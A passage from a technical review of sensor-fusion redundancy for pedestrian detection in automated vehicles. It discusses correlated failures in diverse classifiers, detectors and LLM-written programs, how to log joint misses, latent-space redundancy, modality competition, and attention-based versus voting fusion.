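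That fits Littlewood and Miller's model, since a digit that is hard to read from one side may be easy to read from another. But the views also made the task much harder, so the views and the accuracy changed at the same time. The networks were only 70% to 82% accurate, although digits are normally easier to classify than letters. Even at that accuracy, if the five networks had failed independently, they would all have been wrong on only about 1 digit in 1,100, compared with about 3 in 100 in the experiment. The figure of 0.25 is not an estimate for a camera and a lidar, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly to sensors that differ physically.

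### Five cameras and five models in a driving simulator

Pedestrian detection differs from classifying digits because one image can contain many objects, and a detector can find some of them, miss others and invent a few. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for this case, which count errors object by object and do not depend on a voting rule. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector got right. Certainty is the share that all of them got right. For a set $S$ of images,

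$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{\left|\bigcap_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|},\qquad \text{certainty}=1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{\left|\bigcup_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|}.$$

Here $O(x)$ contains every real object in image $x$ and every false one that some detector reported, and $E_i(x)$ contains the real objects that detector $i$ missed and the false ones it reported. If an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog, and two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

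Nagao and Machida applied the measures to images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In one series of experiments, they ran a single network, YOLOv8n, on images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. In the other, they ran up to five different networks on images from the centre camera. They also calculated the mean average precision (mAP) of the combined output, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a system finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones.

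| Number of cameras or models | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras: coverage | 0.806 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.886 | 0.903 |
| Cameras: certainty | 0.806 | 0.767 | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.687 |
| Cameras: mAP, any one reports | 0.522 | 0.436 | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.387 |
| Cameras: mAP, at least half report | 0.522 | 0.436 | 0.402 | 0.394 | 0.374 |
| Cameras: mAP, all report | 0.522 | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
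| Models: coverage | 0.806 | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Models: certainty | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| Models: mAP, any one reports | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.563 |
| Models: mAP, at least half report | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.559 |
| Models: mAP, all report | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.493 | 0.410 |

With more cameras, coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but the precision of the combined output fell under all three voting rules. Together the cameras had more of the right answers, but the rules could not pick them out.

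The scoring method probably accounts for much of that fall. Nagao and Machida compared every camera's detections with the objects' positions in the centre camera's image. A nearby car appears in a different part of the image from a camera 60 centimetres to the side, so a correct detection can overlap the expected box by too little and count as both a miss and a ghost. On their own, the two outermost cameras scored 0.206 and 0.243, compared with 0.522 for the centre camera. Moving a camera by 60 centimetres does not make it that much worse at detecting cars. Converting all detections to positions on the road before comparing them would have avoided the problem.

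The results with different models do not have this flaw, since all five networks received the same image. Coverage rose to 0.956. Precision was best with four models and a rule that accepted an object if any one of them, or at least half, reported it. Requiring all models to agree did no better than the single model in the first column, YOLOv8n, which was not the best of the five. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588, only slightly below the best vote among four models, at 0.609.

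Similar models tended to compensate less for each other's errors. Nagao and Machida added two more YOLO versions and tested every pair and every group of three. Three YOLO networks together reached a coverage of 0.869, while YOLOv8n paired with FCOS, a detector of a different design, reached 0.922. However, combining different designs did not always give higher coverage. SSD and YOLOv5n also have different architectures, but their coverage of 0.842 was the lowest of any pair.

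Coverage is also inflated because it pools misses and ghosts. Suppose that in one case only the camera reports a real pedestrian, and in another only the lidar-radar channel reports a ghost. Both cases count as correct in the coverage figure, since one channel was right each time. But a voter that only counts reports receives one report from two channels in both cases, so it has to accept both or reject both. Nagao and Machida describe coverage as the maximum accuracy the configuration can achieve, but with two channels such a voter will usually fall below it.

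### Programs written by language models

A vehicle's voter, tracker and fallback channel can be ordinary programs. Developers no longer need several teams to write several versions of such a program, because AI coding agents (language models that write, run and correct code) can produce dozens cheaply. Two studies from 2026 tested whether versions produced this way fail independently.

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to coding agents from five suppliers or projects. They used 23 language models and asked each for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

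This comparison understates the problem, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the Pascal programs alone, we would expect about 3 joint failures if failures were independent, but Ron and colleagues counted 419. Many agents had made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that encloses them, as the task required. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, there were 81 in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

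Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that majority voting still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. However, 27 of the 48 programs had no failures on their own, and 10,296 of the failure-free groups included at least two of these, so they could not fail. Only the other 1,548 avoided failure because imperfect programs corrected each other's errors. Voting removed the effect of the one very poor program but could not correct a mistake that two members shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

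In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on a broader set of 224 programming problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They compared only programs that passed three basic tests. Among these, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a majority of three 90%, and a majority of five 91%.

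The most useful measure is the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement that voting would have brought if the versions had failed independently. This share was 43% for three versions and 44% for five, but only 27% and 24% when all the versions came from the same language model. Changing the programming language made a small difference, and changing the prompt made hardly any. The best pair of models reached 97% reliability, slightly less than the 98% that the stronger model reached alone.

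Nogueira and colleagues also calculated a score for each pair of programs. If programs $i$ and $j$ fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests, independence predicts $F_iF_j/T$ shared failures. The score $Z$ is the observed number minus this prediction, divided by its standard deviation, which works out as

$$Z=\rho\sqrt{T-1}.$$

The average $Z$ score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs. With ten tests per problem, that corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.7, about the same as for image classifiers trained on the same data. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the score rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. However, $Z$ grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many tests for edge cases. The correlation rose only to about 0.8.

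When researchers read through about 650 of the faulty programs, they found that different failures often had the same origin. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its cells were arranged. Programs can therefore fail on mostly different inputs in a test and still share a weakness that would make them all fail together on other inputs.

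The study left out the largest language models, and both studies used short, well-defined tasks. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may not be independent. For a voter with a few dozen lines of code, careful review is probably a better use of effort than writing a second version.

### Measuring joint errors on the vehicle

None of these experiments compared a real camera with a real lidar or radar, so their correlations cannot replace a measurement on the vehicle itself. Developers can take that measurement from recorded drives in five steps.

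1. Take one encounter with a pedestrian as the trial, as in calculating the length of a test.
2. Establish who was really there from a source outside both channels, such as staged pedestrians with position trackers, roadside sensors or annotators who can rewind the recording.
3. Save each channel's output before fusion. For every encounter, log whether both channels were right, only one was, or neither was, together with the light, the weather, the distance and the drive it came from.
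4. Compare the number of joint misses with the number that independence predicts, separately for each condition.
5. Report an interval for every rate, and count ghosts in a table of their own.

The second step takes the most effort, but a log of disagreements between the channels cannot replace it. The vehicle can record these disagreements without labels, but the log omits pedestrians that both channels miss, which are the cases that matter. Suppose the channels meet 10,000 pedestrians. Both detect 9,674 of them, only the camera detects 126, only the lidar-radar channel detects 176, and both miss 24. Someone who has only the first three of these four counts can estimate the fourth as 126 × 176 / 9,674, or about 2. This estimate assumes that the channels fail independently, so it cannot show whether they do.

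With the conditions added, the complete log might look like this.

| Condition | Encounters | Camera misses | Lidar-radar misses | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 40 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Clear night | 1,500 | 90 | 20 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Heavy rain or fog | 500 | 70 | 90 | 12.6 | 21 |
| All together | 10,000 | 200 | 150 | 3.0 | 24 |

Overall, the channels fail together eight times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Assuming independence within each condition and adding up the predictions gives 14 joint misses, compared with 3 for the pooled data, so about half of the excess arises because both channels do worse in rain and fog. The other 10 joint misses come from pedestrians who were hard for both channels to detect even within one condition, and more careful logging might show that most of them were far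 away or half hidden. Keeping the vehicle parked in heavy rain and fog would avoid 21 of the 24 joint misses and eliminate 5% of its encounters.

The error correlation in this example is about 0.12, which is easy to misread on its own. If one channel fails much more often than the other, the correlation cannot come near 1, even if every miss of the better channel is also a miss of the worse one. In the two digit readers that Doran and Reif tested, at least 45% of the better network's errors were shared, about 28 times what independence predicts, yet the correlation was only about 0.23 and could not have exceeded 0.51 with those error rates. It is clearer to say that the lidar-radar channel misses 12% of the pedestrians the camera misses, compared with 1.5% of pedestrians overall.

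The share of the possible improvement achieved, which Nogueira and colleagues use for programs, can mislead here too. Adding the second channel reduces the misses from 200 to 24, and independence would have reduced them to 3, so the vehicle achieves 89% of the possible improvement. But a safety case that assumed independence would still underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of eight.

These figures need confidence intervals because joint misses are rare. One joint miss in 8,000 clear-day encounters is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,700. For rain and fog, 21 in 500 gives a range of roughly 3% to 6%, but only if the encounters are independent. If most of the 21 happened on one foggy evening, the real uncertainty is much larger. The usual solution is to draw whole drives at random from the log, with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this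 many times to see how much the rate varies. A log with only three or four foggy drives cannot give a useful interval, however many pedestrians the vehicle passed on them.

Shared ghosts need to be counted separately from shared misses because they have different causes and consequences. For example, a cloud of steam might produce a shared ghost by looking solid to a camera and also reflecting laser pulses. A pooled error count would be the same for a pair of channels with 24 shared misses as for a pair with 24 shared ghosts.

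Ghosts also have no natural number of trials, since nobody can count the places where a detector correctly reported nothing. Developers can instead count ghosts per hour of driving and calculate how often those from two channels would overlap by chance. If the camera produces two ghosts an hour and the lidar-radar channel three, each lasting one second, they should overlap in time by chance about once in 300 hours, and even less often in the same place. Several matching ghosts in 300 hours would point to a shared cause.

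Recording whether two wrong outputs match is also useful. Bloomfield and colleagues cite character recognition experiments in which the benefit of diversity depended partly on whether channels that failed together gave the same wrong answer. For example, two channels may both detect a pedestrian but wrongly place her outside the vehicle's path. Comparing their outputs can reveal the error only if they put her in different places.

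## Judging redundancy inside latent representations

Counting joint errors requires a separate prediction from each channel. Many perception networks do not produce these, because they combine latent representations of their sensor data and then make a single prediction. An assessor therefore has to look for any redundancy in the latent representations.

### The proposal of Kirchner and colleagues

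Kirchner and colleagues want to reproduce the redundancy of ISO 26262 inside one network built from Transformers, whose main operation is attention. Their general design has a separate encoder for each modality, or type of input, such as camera images, lidar scans and depth maps. Because the encoders share one latent space, a later layer can process a lidar vector in the same way as a camera vector. After attention combines the vectors, decoders turn the result into outputs, such as boxes around pedestrians or driving commands. The same decoders work with any combination of sensors.

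Kirchner and colleagues liken the encoders to redundant subsystems and the attention step to a voter with a monitor. They say that if the remaining modalities contain "sufficient task-relevant mutual information", continued operation after the loss of a sensor is directly analogous to fail-operational subsystems under ASIL decomposition. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another.

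This concept paper reports no experiments and leaves three tasks to future work: verifying "representational independence", monitoring the fusion step and validating fail-operational behaviour in real failures. A safety case would need all three, so developers can use the paper as a design to test but not as evidence.

The condition also lacks a threshold, and bits are an awkward unit for one. Suppose a pedestrian is present in one scene in 1,000, and the camera detects nine out of ten of them with no false detections. The camera then supplies 87% of the information about whether a pedestrian is present, which may sound sufficient even though it misses one pedestrian in ten.

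### What the implementation leaves independent

The early fusion in their implementation removes most of the separation on which the comparison with ISO 26262 rests.

| Part | General design | Described implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor hardware | Separate | Separate |
| Data before encoding | Separate | Merged, using the calibration between camera and lidar |
| Encoder | One for each modality | One Vision Transformer for the merged data |
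| Fusion and decoders | Shared | Shared |

If the camera fails, the vehicle can still use the stored calibration to project the lidar points into a depth map. Kirchner and colleagues expect the network to still interpret the scene from this map. That might work if the developers also trained the Vision Transformer on depth maps without camera images. Even then, the projection keeps only the points inside the camera's field of view, so with a lidar that scans all around the vehicle, the network would receive no points from the sides or behind.

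The depth maps in the list of modalities are "monocular", meaning a network estimates them from a single camera image. Such a map is a virtual sensor, so it adds a modality but no further observation of the street. The implementation has a separate encoder for text, but that encoder processes requests from the driver and cannot detect a pedestrian.

The physical devices therefore remain independent, since a broken lidar need not damage the camera. The encoders are independent only in the general design, and only if the developers also train them separately. Neither version has independent fusion or decoding. The comparison with a voter is also weak, because a voter compares finished answers, which these encoders do not produce.

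In *LiteFusion*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) built and tested a network that likewise has no separate lidar encoder. They started from a camera-only detector and fed lidar geometry into its layers. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, this raised the mean average precision from 41.9 to 62.3 out of 100. Without lidar data, the new network scored 36.1, less than the original camera detector. Ren and colleagues rightly call the lidar a complementary source.

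### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Whether the remaining sensors carry enough information depends on how the information is divided between them. Williams and Beer proposed a way to divide it in 2010. Let $Y$ be the answer, such as whether a pedestrian is present, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two sources. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) defines redundant information $R$ as what both sources reveal about $Y$, unique information $U_1$ or $U_2$ as what only one of them reveals, and synergistic information $S$ as what emerges only from the two together. These parts satisfy

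$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2,$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S.$$

Two examples show the extremes. In both, the answer is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- **Copies:** each source is a copy of the answer. Either one reveals the whole bit, and the second adds nothing to the first, so $R=1$ and the other parts are zero.
- **Exclusive-or:** the sources are two independent coin flips, and the answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. One flip alone reveals nothing, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. Together they reveal the whole bit, so $S=1$ and the other parts are zero.

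In both examples, a network can learn to always answer correctly. The table also includes a network that receives two copies but has learned to use only one.

| Network | Accuracy with both sources | With only the first | With only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, network can use either | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies, network uses only the first | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | 100% | 50% | 50% |

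Fused accuracy is the same in all three rows, so it is not evidence of redundancy. The middle row shows why the condition set by Kirchner and colleagues is necessary but not sufficient. The remaining sensor must carry the information, its encoder must preserve it, and the decoder must be able to extract it when the other vector is missing.

Synergy occurs in perception too. A camera measures the angle a figure fills and a radar measures its distance, but calculating its height requires both measurements. *BioSync* (2026), a paper on wearable health sensors, tests fusion on a similar problem, in which the class is the sign of the product of a heart signal and a brain signal. Kirchner and colleagues count combining "partially orthogonal" information as a second benefit of their design. This improves performance while all the sensors work, but when one fails, the vehicle loses that sensor's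 unique information and any synergistic information that depends on it.

The exclusive-or also shows that "representational independence" is the wrong goal if one takes it literally. The two coin flips are completely independent and provide no redundancy. If two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are each enough to determine the answer, then

$$I(Z_1;Z_2)\ge H(Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of information in the answer. Two encoders that both detect the pedestrian must therefore produce statistically dependent vectors. A safety case needs their errors to be independent.

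The four parts are hard to measure in a real network. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out that there are three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition of one part. The one-bit examples have only one solution because no part can be negative, but other cases depend on the definition. Suppose the camera reads one random bit, the lidar reads another, and the answer is the pair. Williams and Beer's measure gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. A later measure by Bertschinger and colleagues, which *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) uses, gives one unique bit for each sensor and no redundancy. The later result is the right one for safety, since losing either sensor loses half the answer. A developer who reports redundancy in bits should state which measure they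 used, but a miss rate with one sensor removed is easier to defend.

### How much real sensors overlap

Real sensors lie between these extremes. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings and checked which of them found each labelled object.

| Objects | Both found it | Only camera | Only lidar | Neither |
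|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| All objects within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| All objects beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

Only 28% of the pedestrians were covered redundantly, while 34.5% depended on one particular sensor. Neither detector found 37% of the pedestrians, compared with the 29% expected if their misses were independent. The error correlation is about 0.31. This is well below the roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for image classifiers, as one would hope for sensors that work on different physical principles, but far too high to estimate the joint miss rate by multiplying the individual rates.

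These miss rates do not apply directly to pedestrians in a vehicle's path. The recordings include distant and half-hidden people, and a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough when seen from above. A position error of 40 centimetres counts as a miss for a person 70 centimetres wide, which penalises the camera for judging distance poorly. The shares also depend on the detectors. With an older camera detector, the camera-only share of pedestrians was 6.4%, less than half the figure in the table. Cao and colleagues did not count ghosts.

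### Why joint training can leave a sensor unused

Developers usually train all the encoders of a fusion network together, using only the error of the fused output. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically how one encoder can then fail to learn. It analyses a simplified network that has single-layer encoders and adds their outputs before choosing a class.

1. Both encoders start with random weights. For each class, one of them happens to respond slightly more strongly to the feature that identifies it.
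2. Early in training, a response grows roughly in proportion to its own square or a higher power, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. If two responses start at 0.012 and 0.010 and grow with their squares, the first reaches 1 while the second is still at about 0.06.
3. Once the leading encoder gets the training examples right, the error becomes small, and little is left to train the other encoder.
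4. The other encoder stays close to its random starting point for that class.

A sensor that shows the class more clearly is more likely to win this competition, but Huang and colleagues prove that the weaker one can also win by chance. The fused network still reaches zero training error. They also prove that, with $K$ classes, a losing encoder tested alone is wrong on at least $1/K$ of new inputs, as if it failed on one entire class. They call this "almost random guessing", which overstates the result, since random guessing would be wrong on all but $1/K$ of inputs.

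This matters for pedestrian detection because the competition happens separately for each class. A camera encoder might learn to recognise cars but never pedestrians, and an average over all classes could hide this. Huang and colleagues found a similar failure when they classified items from pictures and text. After joint training, the image encoder alone scored zero on some classes, such as "fabric", which a network trained only on images could sometimes recognise.

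When a vehicle's perception network is trained on both camera and lidar data, the camera branch usually learns less than the lidar branch. *SiMO* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because lidar measures positions in three dimensions directly, while a camera network has to infer them from flat images. *Fusion4CA* (2026) likewise argues that the training signal hardly guides the camera branch when lidar is enough for most of the task. It therefore adds another camera branch with its own training signal.

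The comparison by Ren and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. The scores are mean average precision on nuScenes, out of 100.

| Network | Camera and lidar | Lidar missing |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (MIT version) | 68.5 | 0.5 |
| TransFusion | 66.3 | 11.6 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 |
| LiteFusion, largest version | 67.8 | 39.2 |

BEVFusion has the highest fused score but detects almost nothing without lidar. Much better detection is possible from images alone, since the camera-only detector that Cao and colleagues used scores 55.0 on nuScenes.

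Modality competition is only one possible explanation for such a collapse. Wen and colleagues emphasise another, which calls for a different remedy. In their explanation, fusion creates a new kind of vector and the decoder learns to use only that kind. The camera encoder may then have learned its task well, but the decoder cannot use its output without the lidar's contribution.

### Modality dropout and separate training

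Modality dropout means leaving out one sensor's representation at random during training. *UniBEV* (2023) did this with a fixed probability. When the lidar is missing, the network can reduce its error only by using the camera, so the camera encoder receives a training signal and the decoder is also trained on inputs that contain only camera vectors. *MambaFusion* (2026) used a dropout probability of 15%, and its network kept 85% of its mean average precision without cameras and 67% without lidar.

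Dropout does not always work. Wen and colleagues used it to train a version of BEVFusion in simulated traffic, where several vehicles share what their sensors detect. The network scored 94 out of 100 with both sensors, 92 with lidar alone and 0 with cameras alone. They also moved only the fusion step of UniBEV into a different network, which scored 0 with cameras alone. Ren and colleagues list 35.0 for the original UniBEV network with cameras alone on real recordings, so the benefit of dropout seems to depend heavily on the rest of the design.

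Their own method, SiMO, avoids the competition by training the encoders separately. They take encoders from trained single-sensor networks and freeze their weights. Next they train a small alignment module for each sensor, one at a time, and then the fusion step with both sensors. Finally, they fine-tune the fusion step while dropping one sensor's vector half the time. The table shows average precision, where a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least 70%.

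| Training | Both sensors | Lidar alone | Cameras alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, without dropout | 94 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint, with dropout | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate, without dropout | 95 | 26 | 0 |
| Separate, with dropout | 95 | 94 | 45 |

The third row helps separate the two explanations. The camera encoder came from a working camera-only network, so it had learned its task, yet the fused network still scored zero with cameras alone. The fault must have been in the later layers. In this experiment, the fused network needed both separate training, which protected the encoders, and dropout, which taught the later layers to use them one at a time.

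This is encouraging, but the simulated data contain labels only for vehicles, so the experiment provides no evidence about pedestrians. Wen and colleagues also tried real recordings from a car and a roadside unit, each with a single forward-facing camera. At 50% overlap, the score with cameras alone was 2.2, about the same as for a network trained only on cameras. Separate training preserves an encoder's performance, so it doesn't help when the encoder performs poorly on its own. Dropout also lowered the score with both sensors on these recordings, from 64.5 to 51.8.

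A network trained to handle missing sensors may still perform poorly when a sensor is faulty. When Wen and colleagues added strong random noise to the lidar points, SiMO's score at 50% overlap fell from 98 to 78, while BEVFusion's fell only from 94 to 92. They suspect that BEVFusion's convolutional fusion smooths out the noise, whereas SiMO passes it on.

*ModalPatch* (2026) instead predicts a missing representation from earlier frames. When sensor data dropped out 10% of the time, this raised mean average precision by an average of 4.7 points across several detectors. The detectors found objects even while both sensors were missing, which is possible only because the network carries over information from earlier frames. This helps during a brief interruption, but those frames cannot show a pedestrian stepping onto the road during the gap. Scores measured with short, random interruptions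 are therefore not evidence that a vehicle can continue after permanently losing a sensor.

### Checks on a trained network

Before running any test, an assessor should trace each encoder's inputs back to the sensors, because a test of "the camera encoder alone" is meaningless if lidar data still reach that encoder. The assessor can then use three kinds of check.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
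|---|---|---|
| Decode the task from one encoder | Whether its vector contains enough to find pedestrians | Whether the fused network uses that information |
| Remove or swap one vector | How much the fused output depends on each sensor | How the network reacts to real fog, dirt or glare |
| Compare the vectors for similarity | Whether one decoder might be able to read both | Whether either contains the pedestrian |

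A single encoder is worth testing with two decoders. Running the network's existing decoder with the other encoder's vector missing shows what the vehicle would do. Training a small new decoder on the frozen encoder shows what its vector contains. If only the new decoder detects pedestrians, the encoder is good and the fault is in the fusion step or the existing decoder. If both decoders fail but a separate network trained on that sensor succeeds, the encoder probably learned too little during joint training. The new decoder should be small, because a large one could learn much of the task itself and make a poor encoder look good.

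UniBEV's test procedure covers lidar and camera together, lidar alone and camera alone, and compares the results with those of networks trained on one sensor. It also averages the three scores to measure robustness. A safety case should not rely on that average, because BEVFusion would score 62 in the simulated traffic even though it detects nothing with cameras alone. The safety case should also report separate scores for pedestrians and for each condition, such as night or rain.

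Removing a vector is easy, but the result can be ambiguous. If the output stays the same without the camera, either the lidar is sufficient or the network did not use the camera in the first place. A second run that removes the lidar instead distinguishes the two cases, as in the table of one-bit networks. Developers usually replace the missing vector with zeros, which the network may never have encountered in training. They should instead use whatever the vehicle would supply after a failure.

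Swapping vectors between recordings tests a more dangerous case, in which a sensor is wrong rather than missing. Developers can record the same street twice, once with a staged pedestrian and once empty, then combine the lidar vector from the first recording with the camera vector from the second. This imitates a camera channel that has missed the pedestrian. If she disappears from the fused output, a wrong camera can override a correct lidar. Developers should repeat the test with the lidar wrong and the camera correct. The combination is artificial, and differences in light or traffic may affect the result, so it is best to make the two recordings within minutes of each other.

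Similarity measures are the easiest to misread. Wen and colleagues used Procrustes analysis, which transforms one set of vectors to fit another as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The difference between camera and lidar vectors fell from 0.67 before SiMO's fusion module to 0.05 after it. But according to their pseudocode, the module adds the features of both sensors to each of its two outputs. If both sensors were running during the measurement, this addition produced some of the similarity.

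Even an accurate measurement of similarity would not establish redundancy. Two vectors that describe only the weather could match perfectly without containing any information about pedestrians. Vectors could also match poorly even though both encode the same pedestrian, because they do so in different forms. Nor is low similarity evidence of independent errors, since two very different encodings can both omit a child hidden behind a van.

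Developers can find such shared omissions by attaching a decoder to each encoder and logging both predictions for every encounter, as they would for separate channels. The log should also include the fused output, because the fusion step can discard a pedestrian that one of the decoders found.

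## Combining redundant predictions by attention or by voting

An assessor can work out in advance when a fixed voting rule will miss a pedestrian that one channel detected. Attention-based fusion instead depends on weights that the network recalculates for every scene, in a way it learned during training.

### Fixed rules for two and three channels

Suppose each of two channels misses a pedestrian with probability $p$ and reports a pedestrian in an empty scene with probability $q$, independently of the other. The percentages are for $p$ = 2% and $q$ = 0.5%.

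| The vehicle brakes when | Misses | Ghosts | Misses, example | Ghosts, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either channel reports | $p^2$ | $2q-q^2$ | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| both channels report | $2p-p^2$ | $q^2$ | 4.0% | 0.0025% |

The choice also depends on how rare pedestrians are. In a million scenes, of which 1,000 contain a pedestrian, braking on either report misses 0.4 pedestrians on average and produces almost 10,000 false alarms, while waiting for both reports misses about 40 and produces 25. Each additional pedestrian detected brings about 250 more false alarms. Passengers would not put up with that many emergency stops, but they might hardly notice the vehicle easing off the accelerator. A vehicle can use both rules, slowing gently on one report and braking hard on two, as long as the gentle slowing is enough to protect a pedestrian whom the second channel never detects.

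Suppose each channel misses a pedestrian with probability $p$, and both miss the same pedestrian with probability $m$. A rule that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian fails with probability $m$, and a rule that waits for both reports fails with probability $2p-m$. For a fixed $p$, more shared misses therefore make the first rule worse and the second better. In the example log of 10,000 encounters, the camera missed 200 pedestrians and the lidar-radar channel missed 150, including 24 that the camera also missed. The first rule would miss 24 pedestrians and the second 326.

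With three channels, a voter can take the median of their values. If one channel is wrong, the median still lies within the range of the other two, however large the error. For example, if three channels place a pedestrian at 20.1, 20.4 and 80 metres, the median is 20.4 metres, whereas the average is 40.2. A 2-out-of-3 vote gives the equivalent guarantee for yes-or-no answers, since one wrong channel cannot change the result if the other two are right.

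Neither rule helps if two channels are wrong, and a single faulty channel can still determine the outcome when the other two disagree. Suppose two working channels give a distant pedestrian confidences of 0.9 and 0.3, and the vehicle reacts to anything above 0.5. The faulty third channel then determines whether the median exceeds 0.5.

### How attention weighs the channels

Attention replaces the fixed rule with a weighted average. In the detectors considered here, a query vector $\mathbf q$ encodes one possible object and its approximate position. Channel $i$ supplies a key $\mathbf k_i$, which determines its weight, and a value $\mathbf v_i$, which is the content to be mixed. The calculation has three steps:

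$$s_i=\frac{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf k_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i a_i\mathbf v_i.$$

The score $s_i$ is high when the query and the key point in similar directions, and $d$ is the number of components in each. The exponential makes every weight $a_i$ positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses this formula to examine the area around each possible object. It adds $-\infty$ to the scores of all vectors from elsewhere in the scene, which makes their weights zero.

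A real network mixes many long vectors and processes the result further, but a toy example with one number per channel shows the main effect. A pedestrian is present in every row of the table, and the vehicle reacts if the fused value is above 0.5.

| Case | Channel outputs | Scores | Weights | Fused value | 2-out-of-3 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.90 | detects |
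| First channel wrong | 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.18 | detects |
| First two blinded by fog | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.87 | misses |

When the first channel is wrong and has a high score, attention misses a pedestrian whom two channels detected. In fog, it detects a pedestrian whom voting misses. In both cases, one channel contradicts the other two and has a much higher score. Attention therefore does better than voting only to the extent that high scores go to channels that are right. If the street in the last row were empty and the third channel's detection were false, the numbers would be the same and the vehicle would brake unnecessarily.

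Even if the wrong channel scored only 2.2 instead of 4, barely above its normal score, its weight would be 0.47 and the fused value would be just under 0.5. Scores can rise for trivial reasons, because doubling the length of a key vector doubles its score. If glare made the camera's keys longer, the camera would gain influence just when it was less reliable. Many networks normalise their vectors, which limits this particular effect.

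With only two channels, as in the example vehicle, equal attention scores are enough to make the system miss her. If the camera outputs 0.05 and the lidar-radar channel outputs 0.9, the average is 0.475, which is below the limit.

### What this means for a safety case

Kirchner and colleagues liken attention to a voter and call it "implicit runtime arbitration". However, a voter limits each channel to one vote, whereas attention can give one channel a weight arbitrarily close to 1. Engineers can also prove what a voter does for every possible input, while testing attention covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

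How the weights respond to a rare fault depends on the training data. If the recordings contain no half-frozen camera, the network has not been trained to give such a camera a low score, and the weight it receives is largely accidental. The number of vectors can also give one sensor more influence without anyone having decided to trust it more. If a camera supplies 3,000 vectors and a lidar 1,000, all with equal scores, three quarters of the mixture comes from the camera.

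The fusion step is also a single point of failure, since an error there can discard correct evidence from every channel at once.

Attention also makes it impossible to validate the channels separately and then rely on both sets of results. In the toy example, the second channel's weight fell from 0.42 to 0.11 when the first channel failed, although the second channel's output and score had not changed. Similarly, retraining the camera encoder can change how much lidar evidence reaches the output, even if the lidar encoder stays the same.

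### Tests with sensors removed or degraded

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten camera-lidar networks on nuScenes recordings with some sensor data removed. The ten included its own network, MoME, and most of the others were a few years old. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) out of 100 for six of the ten.

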